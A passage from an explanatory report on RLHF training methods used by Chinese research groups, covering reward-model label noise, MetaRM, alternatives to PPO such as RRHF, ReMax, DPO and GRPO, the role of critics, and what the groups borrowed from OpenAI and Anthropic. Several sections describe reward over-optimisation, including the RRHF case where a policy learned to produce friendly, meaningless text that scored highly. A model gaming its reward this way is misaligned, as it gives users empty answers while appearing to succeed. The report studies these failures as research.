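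The third remedy, an adaptive margin, asks for a wider score gap on pairs with a stronger preference. Both papers print the loss as −[log σ(r_w − r_l) − μ]. Taken literally, this would do nothing, because μ is a fixed number for each pair and adding a constant to a loss doesn't change the training. The intended formula is presumably the one Meta used for Llama 2, with the margin inside the logistic function:

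loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − μ)

When a reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, adding a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.31, so training keeps widening the gap.

The follow-up combines softening and margins by using the strength as the label. The target for p becomes σ(μ), so the three pairs above would have targets of 0.3%, 50% and 99.99%. This flips the first label, makes the second neutral and keeps the third. The new reward model therefore learns to reproduce the average output of the ten old ones, including any mistakes they share.

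### Effects on the reward model and on PPO

The group tested the reward models on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels, and on the pairs where the two agreed. With ordinary training, performance peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell on all three. Adding only a margin reduced the decline, while methods that flipped or softened doubtful labels kept performance stable. The ordinary model had the highest peak on the original labels but not on the other two sets, which suggests it had partly learned the annotators' mistakes.

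The group trained on about 151,000 pairs in batches of 32, so 4,500 steps is just short of one full pass. It ran PPO with reward models from the end of the first pass, before most of that decline. The decline therefore can't account for the differences that appeared during PPO.

The group switched off the KL penalty to expose the effect of each reward model. With the ordinary and margin-only models, KL divergence rose sharply and fluctuated late in training. With the models trained on flipped or softened labels, it rose linearly, and perplexity stayed fairly steady. An unreliable reward model may therefore have been part of the reason Fudan's first study found the penalty essential. However, these runs lasted 2,000 iterations, compared with 10,000 steps for PPO-max, so training could still have collapsed later.

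The follow-up reports how the finished models performed. GPT-4 compared each one with a model trained by ordinary RLHF on 100 prompts of each kind. The table shows wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

| Change to the reward model | Harmful requests | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 |
| Flipped labels | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 |
| Flipped labels and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 |
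| Strength as a soft label | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 |

Correcting labels helped greatly on harmful requests, where Wang and colleagues suspect the HH-RLHF labels are noisiest. On helpfulness, the largest lead is 12 points with a margin of error of about 13, so there may have been no gain. On summaries, where the labels were cleaner to begin with, using the margin helped more than flipping labels. All four methods also modestly raised scores on two general chatbot tests. On the one for which the paper gives answer lengths, answers grew from 338 tokens to between 356 and 386, so some of that gain may be due to length.

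### Contrastive learning

The other two remedies are meant to help the reward model with unfamiliar answers. Wang and colleagues plotted its internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each answer, and found that chosen and rejected answers overlapped heavily. Contrastive learning trains a model to keep different texts apart. In the SimCSE version, the reward model reads each answer twice with a random 5% of its internal values switched off, which gives two slightly different representations, h_i and h′_i. The extra loss is:

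loss_i = −log( exp(sim(h_i, h′_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(h_i, h′_j)/τ) )

Here sim measures similarity, τ controls how sharply the loss separates close cases, and the sum covers every answer in the batch. Suppose τ is 0.1, an answer's similarity to its own second reading is 0.9, and the batch contains one other answer. The loss is 0.47 if the similarity to that other answer is 0.85, and 0.02 if it is 0.5. The group added this loss to the usual one. It also tried SwAV, which sorts representations into clusters and checks that both readings land in the same one. It applied both methods to the answers themselves and to the difference between the two answers in a pair.

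Rewards during PPO became steadier, again without a KL penalty, and the finished models were slightly better than the baseline. Applying SimCSE directly to the answers worked best. The loss uses no preference labels, so it can help the reward model distinguish between two answers but not determine which one people would prefer.

### MetaRM

The last remedy, MetaRM, adapts the reward model to the policy's latest answers without new human labels. It starts from a measure of how widely the reward model's scores differ across k answers to the same prompt:

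J = (2/k²) · Σ σ(|r(x, s_i) − r(x, s_j)|), summed over all pairs of answers

For two answers with equal scores J is 0.25, and for a gap of 2 it is 0.44. Each training step then works like this:

1. Calculate J on a batch of answers from the current policy.
2. Move the reward model's parameters temporarily in the direction that increases J: θ′ = θ + η · ∂J/∂θ.
3. Calculate the ordinary loss, L, on human comparisons using the temporary parameters.
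4. Apply the resulting gradient to the original parameters: θ_new = θ − α · ∂L(θ′)/∂θ′.

By the paper's derivation, this gives more weight to human comparisons that also teach the model to separate the new answers. Razin and colleagues' later work on reward variance suggests why that could help, since PPO learns slowly when all the answers score about the same. But J increases with any separation, even if the answers are in the wrong order, so only the old comparisons push the new answers into the correct order.

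The group alternated between MetaRM and PPO for several rounds, this time with a KL penalty. Human judges compared each round's model with the SFT model. The table again shows wins and losses as percentages.

| Round | Harmful requests | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48–20 | 44–17 | 54–30 |
| 2 | 63–9 | 65–8 | 57–31 |
| 3 | 72–6 | 69–2 | 63–22 |
| 4 | 68–5 | 65–12 | 77–16 |
| 5 | not run | not run | 69–19 |

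Reward kept rising in the fourth round of dialogue training even though win rates slipped, so MetaRM delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. MetaRM's best rounds beat ordinary PPO by 58–18 on harmful requests, 67–5 on helpfulness and 54–27 on summaries. This comparison somewhat favours MetaRM, because the group chose its best round after seeing the results and appears to have run ordinary PPO for only one round. A fair test would have run both for the same number of rounds.

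### The released data, and whether ten similar models share a bias

Three days after the paper, the group released its training code and an annotated copy of HH-RLHF through *MOSS-RLHF*. The *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned* lists 151,000 training pairs and 17,000 validation pairs. Each pair includes its mean strength, its spread and the individual models' scores, so other groups can choose their own cut-off. GPT-4 labelled only the validation set, so the "cleaned" training data depends entirely on the ten reward models.

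Those ten models shared a base model and data and differed only in the order of training. Averaging them removes the effects of that order, but if all ten are biased towards long answers, the average will wrongly count an annotator's correct choice of a short answer as a mistake. Zhipu had balanced its pairs by length to avoid this bias in its reward model, and Fudan had found the bias in its own Chinese reward model.

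In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google had just shown that reward models in an ensemble can share errors. They pretrained five copies of a model from different random seeds and built five reward models on each. Reward models built on the same copy overrated each other's top-scoring answers, compared with reward models built on another copy. Ensembles that combined reward models from different copies worked better, but their members still shared some errors, such as scoring formulaic answers too highly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that if reward models share a bias, adding more of them brings the policy closer to that bias.

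Some of the bias comes from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest and a Gemma-based model scored "Love" highest, though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. All ten of Fudan's models were based on Llama, so its study could not have shown this difference.

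GPT-4's agreement is Fudan's best evidence against this objection, since GPT-4 had a different developer and different training. But it only partly answers the objection, because GPT-4 also tends to favour long responses.

### Later tests of the label-noise finding

Yeh and Li (2025) tested the method directly in *Clean First, Align Later*. They estimated strength with eight reward models, then removed or flipped the weakest pairs. They also tried a majority vote of six public reward models from different developers. They trained Llama 3 on each version of HH-RLHF with SFT and DPO, then scored its answers with a separate reward model.

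| Treatment of doubtful pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.00 |
| Fudan's strength measure, removed | 6.33 |
| Fudan's strength measure, flipped | 5.25 |
| Vote of six different models, removed | 7.29 |
| Vote of six different models, flipped | 7.01 |

The mixed committee did far better, which fits the shared-bias objection, though its members were also strong models trained on other data. The small gain from removing pairs by Fudan's measure is unreliable. Removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the pairs gave scores of 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, and the table shows only the best. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, removing pairs made the model worse.

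Flipping by strength had helped Fudan, but it clearly worsened Yeh and Li's results. One possible reason is that they also used the chosen answers for SFT, so their model learned to imitate whichever answer the flip had marked as chosen. They note that flipping helps only if the other answer is good.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined HH-RLHF by hand in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and identified six sources of unreliable labels, only one of which was a plain mistake. Where their annotators disagreed, the usual reasons were subjective questions (28%), different criteria (29%) and different thresholds for the same criterion (37%). In other pairs, both answers were harmful or false and the original annotators had no way to reject both, so flipping the label would still mark a bad answer as preferred.

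Random label noise may also matter less than Fudan's results suggest. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that reward models kept most of their accuracy after the researchers randomly flipped 30% of the labels. The models became less confident, though, and their predictions fell towards 50% sooner on HH-RLHF than on most of the other datasets, a sign that its labels were noisier from the start. Errors that follow a pattern are a greater danger than random ones, as with ChatGLM's reward model.

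HH-RLHF still looks unusually noisy when checked with newer methods. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an error-detection program that flagged 39% of HH-RLHF samples, compared with 6% for UltraFeedback and 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, a Peking University dataset. The 39% isn't comparable with Fudan's 25% because Pan and colleagues judged answers one at a time, so a decent answer that lost to a better one could look mislabelled.

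Their remedy ignores a fixed share of the training examples, the ones whose labels agree least with those of similar texts. On three cleaner datasets with artificially flipped labels, it predicted the true labels better than 15 other noise-handling methods by most measures. The benefit was smaller when the reward model was used to train a policy. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, the safety score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model rose only from 0.727 to 0.745.

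## Was PPO needed at all?

PPO was probably not needed for the kind of chatbot that Chinese groups were building in 2023. Several methods have since trained language models on a reward model's scores without PPO's critic, which saves memory and leaves fewer settings to tune. But pattern collapse is still a risk without the critic, because it comes from the reward model's mistakes. Critics partly returned in 2025 and 2026, mainly for long tasks where each attempt takes a lot of compute.

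### The argument against the critic

*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and several partners, made the argument in detail. In robotics and games, a critic has two uses. The same action can lead to different results, so the critic's learned predictions make better use of past experience. A complete attempt can also be slow, so the critic helps by estimating the outcome before the attempt ends.

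Neither use matters much for a chatbot. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the reward model gives a single score at the end. Getting that score is also quick. Li and colleagues put the time at about three seconds or less for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

The critic is usually as large as the policy. Training a model takes more than four times as much memory as running it, so the critic accounts for roughly half of PPO's memory. It also has its own settings to tune, and its errors distort the advantage estimates used to train the policy. Outside China, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues similarly argued in *Back to Basics* that most of the reasons for developing PPO matter less in RLHF.

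### RRHF: learning from a ranking

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, had already proposed a simpler method in April 2023, three months before Fudan's PPO study. The team, from Alibaba and Tsinghua, collected several answers to each prompt before training. The answers could come from the model itself, from other models or from people, and a reward model or a person ranked them. Training then lowers this loss:

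loss = Σ max(0, p_i − p_j) − log π(y_best|x)

Here p is the average log-probability the model assigns to an answer's tokens, and the sum covers every pair in which answer i has a lower reward than answer j. The second term is ordinary SFT on the best answer.

Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the model gives them p values of −1.2, −0.8 and −1.5. B has a higher p than A but a lower reward, so that pair adds 0.4 to the loss. The other two pairs are in the right order and add nothing. Training therefore makes A more likely relative to B, and the SFT term also trains the model to write A.

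RRHF takes one or two models in memory instead of PPO's four, and about 30 more lines of code than SFT. On HH-RLHF prompts, Alpaca-7B's average reward was −1.18 before training, −1.03 after PPO, and −1.03 or −0.96 after RRHF, depending on how the team sampled the answers. In human comparisons with PPO, RRHF won 27, tied 48 and lost 25. But the team took its PPO settings from a public example for a different model, so a better-tuned PPO run might have won.

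RRHF can only learn from the answers it is given. The trained model's average reward was close to that of the best answer collected for each prompt, so the method, like MOSS's preference-aware training, mostly teaches a model to produce the best of what it has seen. To improve on those answers, the team had the model write new ones during training. The average reward jumped to 0.34, but the model produced friendly, meaningless text that thanked the user and offered more help.

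This looks like Fudan's pattern collapse, though the method uses neither PPO nor a critic. A KL penalty fixed it here too, and the resulting reward of −0.86 was still better than PPO's. But the penalty brought back the reference model and added another coefficient to tune. Any method that keeps training on new answers scored by an imperfect reward model therefore has to do some of the stability work that Fudan did.

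### ReMax: one extra answer instead of a critic

ReMax keeps reinforcement learning but drops the critic. It builds on REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its reward. REINFORCE alone failed to improve a 1.3-billion-parameter model because its updates were too noisy. If every answer scores between 9 and 10, for example, REINFORCE strongly raises the probability of all of them, and the small differences between them are hard to learn from.

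ReMax subtracts the reward of a second answer, ŷ, which the policy writes by always choosing the most likely next token:

loss = −( r(x, y) − r(x, ŷ) ) · log π(y|x)

If ŷ scores 1.0 and the sampled answer y scores 1.5, the difference is 0.5, and training makes all of y's tokens more likely. If y scores 0.4, the difference is −0.6, and training makes them less likely. The subtraction doesn't bias the updates, because ŷ doesn't depend on the random choices that produced y. Li and colleagues' proof that the subtraction reduces noise covers only one-token answers with two possible tokens, but they conjectured that the result holds more widely.

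Zhipu also subtracted the score of a reference answer, but it generated that answer once, before training, and kept the critic. ReMax generates a new reference answer at every step, so the subtracted score rises as the policy improves.

In tests with Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, ReMax and PPO reached the same average reward, 5.13. GPT-4 preferred ReMax's answers to PPO's on 63.6% of 805 general prompts. Length may explain some of that lead, since ReMax's answers averaged 178 tokens on the HH-RLHF test prompts and PPO's averaged 132. The results are still good evidence that a chatbot can be trained without a critic. In the final version of the paper, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that ReMax uses about 46% less memory than PPO for a seven-billion-parameter model.

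The claim that ReMax is faster depends on the assumption that sampling is cheap. If g is the time needed to generate an answer and b the time needed to train one model on it, Li and colleagues estimate the time per step as:

PPO: g + 2b  
ReMax: 2g + b

ReMax is faster than PPO when generating responses takes less time than training. In the ReMax paper's tests, each PPO step spent about 5 seconds on generation and 53 on training, partly because PPO had to move data out of the processors' memory to make room. ReMax finished a full run in 2.8 hours, compared with 6.0 for PPO.

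Zhipu, however, found that generation usually took more than 80% of PPO's time. If a PPO step takes 100 seconds and generation takes 80 of them, b is 10, and the same formula gives 170 seconds for a ReMax step. ReMax would still save memory, but it could be much slower for a company with enough processors to run PPO comfortably.

### The reply from Tsinghua

By 2024, many academic groups had replaced PPO with DPO, which Zhipu had also tried. Its loss is:

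loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_SFT(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_SFT(y_l|x) ) ] )

DPO's loss falls as the preferred answer, y_w, becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, y_l. The Tsinghua-led study *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that minimising this loss can produce a model that favours answers found in none of the comparisons. Suppose the SFT model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives answer C, and the only comparison prefers A to B. DPO can minimise its loss by cutting B's probability to zero, even if A's then falls to 0.1 and C's rises to 0.9. In PPO, the KL penalty would rule out C.

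The team then compared the methods on chat, safety and programming. In repeated DPO, the model writes new answers, and a reward model or a set of program tests labels them.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
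| APPS, introductory programming problems | 38.6% | not run | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition programming | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The first three rows are for Llama 2 7B, and the programming results are for a 34-billion-parameter model. PPO's advantage was smallest in chat, where GPT-4 picked its answers over DPO's by 42% to 30% and over repeated DPO's by 36% to 28%. Zhipu had found an even smaller difference between PPO and DPO. PPO didn't help a seven-billion-parameter model with introductory programming problems, of which it solved 29.4% after PPO and 30.0% after SFT.

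Three settings mattered most. With batches of 64 answers, PPO cut the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. The score rose to 38.1% with normalised advantages, 42.3% with larger batches, and 44.4% when the reference model slowly followed the policy. On HH-RLHF, the same three changes raised the score only from 0.706 to 0.718, so they mattered much less for a chatbot. A moving reference also weakens the limit on drift that Fudan relied on, but this is less risky when the reward comes from program tests rather than a reward model.

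Xu and colleagues also found that RRHF scored 0.523 on HH-RLHF, just below SFT. The choice of training answers might explain this. In the RRHF paper's experiments, training Alpaca on only the two answers supplied with each HH-RLHF prompt made it worse.

The study by Xu and colleagues is strong evidence that scoring new answers during training helps, but weak evidence that the critic does. DPO lacks both, so comparing it with PPO can't separate their effects. They didn't test ReMax, which drops only the critic.

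### GRPO: comparing answers with each other

The method that largely displaced PPO came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. The advantage of answer i is:

A_i = ( r_i − average reward of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Take four answers with rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 1.0 and their standard deviation is 0.61.

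| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.63 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.82 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.82 |

Every token in A gets an advantage of 1.63, so training makes them more likely. Tokens in C and D become less likely, and B has no effect. GRPO then uses PPO's clipped objective and adds a KL penalty directly to the loss.

A critic predicts how well the policy usually does on a prompt. GRPO doesn't need one because it measures this by averaging the scores of several attempts. Like Zhipu's reference reward, GRPO also avoids comparing scores between prompts.

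One drawback of GRPO is the extra sampling. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average reward of four answers is typically off from the true mean by 0.5, and the average of 64 by 0.125. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question. GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it doesn't separate the good parts from the bad, and it learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same reward.

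With GRPO, DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. It also improved on Chinese problems that were not part of this training. DeepSeek soon used GRPO on its general-purpose model too, which brought that model closer to human preferences, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

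### When a critic still helps

The review *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO and similar methods, which have no critic, as the default for language models. Methods with a critic dominate in other areas of reinforcement learning.

The strongest early counterexample came from ByteDance. *VAPO* scored 60.4% on the 2024 AIME, about 10 points more than the critic-free *DAPO* with the same base model. Besides pre-training the critic, the team changed how far credit travels back through an answer. With λ fixed at 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of the final reward directly, and depends on the critic's predictions for the rest. The team therefore raised λ for longer answers:

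λ = 1 − 1 / (α × answer length)

If α is 0.05, λ is 0.8 for a 100-token answer and 0.98 for a 1,000-token answer. *VAPO* also used several techniques from critic-free methods, including group sampling, so the critic may not account for all 10 points.

Groups are also awkward for training AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, because GRPO can't use any answer in a group until the slowest one is done. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) went back to one attempt per prompt and a critic, which they updated twice for every policy update. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 23.0% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified before training, 27.0% after training with GRPO, and 29.8% after training with this method. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, then used the method in training GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter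 model.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found that critics are still a major source of instability in training. One cause is the common practice of discarding answers that hit the length limit. If neither the policy nor the critic learns from these answers, the policy can improve its completed answers while leaving more and more unfinished. The fix is to discard them only when updating the policy, so that the critic still learns from them. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) reports that a carefully designed critic, with one answer per prompt, can match or beat group methods, but its comparisons don't count the critic's extra computation and memory.

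Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, explain much of the disagreement by batch size. They estimate how closely an update points in the ideal direction, where 1 is perfect:

accuracy ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of answers in the batch, ν is the noise in the method's updates, and c is the accuracy it would reach with unlimited answers. A critic usually reduces the noise, but its errors can lower c. Suppose c is 0.80 and ν is 100 with a critic, while c is 0.95 and ν is 1,000 without one. With 64 answers, accuracy is 0.50 with the critic and 0.23 without it. With 4,096 answers, it is 0.79 with the critic and 0.85 without it.

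In the training runs, PPO did better than GRPO with smaller batches but lost its lead with larger ones. On mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat PPO with batches of 1,024 or more. For agents working at a computer's command line, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. On these agent tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512 while using about a quarter of the computation (91 processor-hours instead of 342). With batches of 2,048, GRPO needed 18–29% less computation than PPO.

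So a critic may be most useful to groups that have enough memory for one but can generate few samples. That complicates the 2023 case for dropping the critic to save resources. But Wei and colleagues gave their critics information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer or the tests used for grading. Most open-ended chatbot questions have no such answer key, so a critic would probably help less there.

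## What did Chinese groups take from OpenAI and Anthropic?

Chinese groups took the three training stages and most of the formulas from OpenAI, and their stated goals and much of their English data from Anthropic. They credit neither company for their training code. The universities relied most on Western material. They started from models released by American companies, and some trained on text written by OpenAI's models. Baichuan, Zhipu and Alibaba pre-trained their own models and had people compare the answers.

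The table shows what each group reports using. Red-team prompts are requests written to provoke a harmful answer. DeepSpeed is Microsoft's software for training large models, and ZeRO is the memory-saving method it uses.

| | Ideas and formulas | Datasets | Outputs of other developers' models | Base model and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS, Fudan | Anthropic's HHH aims; OpenAI's reward loss and PPO objective | Anthropic's red-team prompts | Conversations and rankings from OpenAI's models | CodeGen; ZeRO |
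| Fudan's PPO study | OpenAI's pre-training mix; Anthropic's imitation loss | HH-RLHF, for English | GPT-4 as a judge | LLaMA; DeepSpeed |
| Fudan's reward-model study | Meta's score margin | HH-RLHF; OpenAI's summary comparisons | ChatGPT conversations; GPT-4's labels | Llama 2; DeepSpeed |
| Safe RLHF, Peking University | OpenAI's reward loss | Anthropic's red-team prompts | Alpaca's answers; GPT-4 as a judge | LLaMA |
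| Baichuan 2 | OpenAI's reward loss; labelling principles like Claude's | None named for RLHF | None in the reward model | Its own model |
| ChatGLM, Zhipu | OpenAI's three stages | None named for RLHF | GPT-4 as a judge | Its own model and PPO system |
| Qwen, Alibaba | OpenAI's three stages; Anthropic's preference pre-training | Anthropic's and OpenAI's comparisons, for testing | None reported | Its own model |

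### Formulas and goals

*Baichuan 2* describes its reward model's loss as consistent with InstructGPT's. Sun and colleagues describe MOSS's reward loss and the objective in their PPO comparison as similar to InstructGPT's. They also adopted Anthropic's HHH (helpful, honest and harmless) aims, and place MOSS in the same line of research as Anthropic's work on having language models write instructions and give feedback.

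Fudan's PPO study drew on both companies. Zheng and colleagues took the mixing in of pre-training text from OpenAI, and from Askell and colleagues at Anthropic they took an addition to the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l) − β · log p(y_w|x)

The first term is the usual one for ranking two answers. The second trains the same network, with its word-predicting layer back in place, to write the preferred answer, y_w. Suppose the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73 and gives each token of that answer a probability of 0.5. The ranking term is 0.31 and the imitation term, averaged over the tokens, is 0.69. With β at 1, Fudan's setting, imitation can therefore make up more of the loss than ranking does. (The paper prints the second term with a plus sign, which would train the model to avoid the preferred answers. This is presumably a slip.)

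Many of the PPO settings that Fudan tested came from outside OpenAI and Anthropic. Zheng and colleagues credit reward clipping to research on Atari games, and they tested a warning in *Easy RL*, a Chinese textbook, about large stores of old samples.

### Datasets

Anthropic's data mattered most to the universities. Fudan used HH-RLHF in both of its studies, and Anthropic's red-team prompts were used even more widely. MOSS's harmful requests and most of the prompts in Peking University's BeaverTails came from them, and Wang and colleagues used some to test whether better reward models made a chatbot safer. Anthropic's crowdworkers therefore had a large influence on what these groups treated as a harmful request.

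All 38,873 prompts that MOSS took were in English. The first version's prompts also included about 590,000 in Chinese, but these covered only helpfulness and honesty. If that version refused harmful requests in Chinese, the behavior probably carried over from English or from the polite, harmless character that OpenAI's model had been instructed to play.

The companies report borrowing less. Baichuan evidently tried training its reward model on other developers' answers before rejecting them. Alibaba tested its reward model on Anthropic's and OpenAI's comparisons but doesn't identify the very large set of comparisons it used for the first step of training. Some of it could have come from public sources.

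### Text from OpenAI's models

The MOSS team used OpenAI's models in almost every stage of training after pre-training. The models expanded the prompts, wrote the conversations and ranked the answers. The team also used another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, to sort the 100,000 real user prompts by type, then used the results to choose new examples.

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human preferences, so a model that imitates its answers picks up some of those preferences, which it would not get from a formula alone. Sun and colleagues blame the same kind of training for text-davinci-003's reluctance to write harmful requests. MOSS needed no paid annotators partly because it drew on preferences that OpenAI had already paid annotators to provide.

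Fudan's reward-model study also depends on OpenAI's work, though less obviously. Before any RLHF, Wang and colleagues trained their chat model on 96,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The model had therefore already learned from answers shaped by OpenAI's RLHF. The study measures the effect of more RLHF on such a model, which could be quite different from the effect on a model trained only on human writing.

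Several groups used GPT-4 as a judge. This is a weaker form of borrowing because they didn't train on its judgments, but they still measured their success partly by how favorably an OpenAI model rated their answers.

### Meta's models and other companies' code

Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023, four days after MOSS opened to the public and too late for MOSS to use. Fudan's PPO study, Peking University and ColossalChat all built on LLaMA.

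LLaMA's licence prevented Fudan from publishing its full English models, so the group released only the differences between their parameters and LLaMA's on the *MOSS-RLHF* page. Users add these differences to their own copy of LLaMA. For example, if a parameter is 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.34 in Fudan's model, the download contains 0.04. The group thanks the Stanford team behind Alpaca for this method.

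Meta published an RLHF recipe with Llama 2 on 18 July. Fudan's PPO study can't have drawn on it, because Fudan had released its first reward model six days earlier. Fudan's second study clearly drew on the recipe, since it used Llama 2 as the base model and adapted Meta's score margin.

The groups got their code from sources other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Fudan's PPO program uses PyTorch, DeepSpeed and Hugging Face's libraries. Hou and colleagues at Zhipu cite Microsoft's and Nvidia's methods for dividing a model among processors.

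### What a citation can prove

Ideas are harder to trace than datasets. The two Fudan studies, the MOSS paper, Baichuan's report and Zhipu's paper all use the same formula to train a reward model on the difference between two scores, but they credit it differently. Baichuan and the MOSS team name InstructGPT. In the Fudan studies, Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, and Wang and colleagues cite a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Zhipu's paper gives no reference. Because the formula is the same, it doesn't indicate which paper a group learned it from.

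References can also be wrong. Zheng and colleagues' paper cites Holtzman and colleagues for the KL penalty, but that work is about sampling text and doesn't involve reinforcement learning. It cites Jaques and colleagues for generalized advantage estimation, but their paper does use a KL penalty, so Zheng and colleagues probably mixed up the reference numbers. They also credit OpenAI's 2020 paper with introducing the penalty, though Ziegler and colleagues had used one in 2019.

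Some citations serve only as a comparison. Baichuan cites Llama 2 because both reward models were more accurate when one answer was much better than the other. Hou and colleagues compare their reward models' accuracy, 59% and 65%, with about 61% for Meta's two smaller models and 64% for its largest. Each company used its own test pairs, so the figures don't show whose reward model was better, though Hou and colleagues consider them comparable. They also discuss Meta's practice of generating several answers and fine-tuning on the best, but don't report using it.

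Baichuan's mention of Claude is the hardest to interpret. The company says it labelled prompts as helpful or harmless using principles "similar to Claude". It doesn't explain which principles, and elsewhere in its report it uses the same reference for Claude as a closed commercial model. Baichuan may have adapted a list that Anthropic had published, written its own rules with the same general aims, or just named a competitor that readers would respect. It probably knew of Anthropic's approach, but the sentence is only weak evidence that it copied any particular rule.

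A missing citation proves little too. The MOSS paper doesn't mention PPO-max in its PPO comparison, although the two studies shared five authors.

### What the groups had to make

Public Western comparisons were almost entirely in English, so anyone who wanted a Chinese reward model trained on human judgements had to collect new ones, as Fudan and Zhipu did. Fudan's Chinese reward model was more accurate than its English one. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to clearer differences between the better and worse answers in the Chinese pairs, whereas many HH-RLHF pairs were close in quality. The higher accuracy may reflect an easier test, as it did with MOSS, and doesn't show that the Chinese model was better at judging the similar answers that PPO produces.

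The groups also needed rules for annotators. A translated English guide would not have covered some problems. Zhipu, for example, told its annotators to mark down answers that switched to English halfway through a Chinese sentence. Hou and colleagues list detailed criteria among their main lessons because, they say, the criteria made annotators' choices more consistent, but they report no agreement figures. Baichuan had to devise its own categories of prompts and attacks.

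Chinese groups used the published settings as a starting point at best. The MOSS team kept InstructGPT's clip range and KL coefficient for its PPO comparison, while Baichuan changed both. The critic's learning rate also varied between groups, from the same as the policy's at Baichuan and Zhipu to about three times as high at Fudan and five times as high at Alibaba. All of these runs produced a usable model, so there may be no single correct value, but a newcomer could not have learned from the Western papers which changes were safe.

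Chinese groups also had to work out large-scale training for themselves. Hou and colleagues found that public PPO programs were too inefficient for training all the parameters of a large model, because the processors spent so much time exchanging data. Zhipu therefore built its own system. Baichuan faced a related problem in pre-training, where it used 1,024 Nvidia A800 processors. Other users and jobs shared its machines, so it wrote software that let a training run gain or lose machines as availability changed.

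### Where Chinese results went further

Some Chinese groups got results that conflicted with the papers they had started from. Fudan's first study contradicted Anthropic on the KL penalty. In the second, Wang and colleagues trained stably without the penalty, which brought them closer to Anthropic's position, and they point out the agreement.

Baichuan's report cites Bai and colleagues at Anthropic for the idea that helpfulness may fall a little as harmlessness rises, but Baichuan found little change in helpfulness in its in-house test.

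Two groups also documented a fault that the standard loss permits. Wang and colleagues found that scores for both good and bad answers jumped at the end of each pass through the data, while the gap between them hardly changed. They call this reward inflation. If the scores of two answers rise from 1.0 and 0.5 to 4.0 and 3.5, the reward model is no better at telling them apart, but PPO receives much larger rewards. Hou and colleagues at Zhipu found that their scores were unstable and introduced a penalty on squared scores, which would limit this kind of rise.

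Zhipu extended OpenAI's work on forgetting by applying a similar remedy to small losses that standard tests miss, such as the model forgetting its own name.

Fudan contributed most directly to the Western work with its annotated copy of HH-RLHF, because anyone who uses Anthropic's data can consult Fudan's estimates of which labels to trust.

### Reception abroad

The Fudan group announced on the *MOSS-RLHF* page that its PPO study had won the best paper award at the NeurIPS 2023 workshop on instruction tuning. The conference's listing confirms that the group presented the work there as *Delve into PPO*, by Zheng, Dou and colleagues, but doesn't mention a prize. The workshop did give awards, and MERL's *Honorable Mention Award at NeurIPS 23 Instruction Workshop* (2023) reports that the laboratory received an honorable mention for a paper on robot planning.

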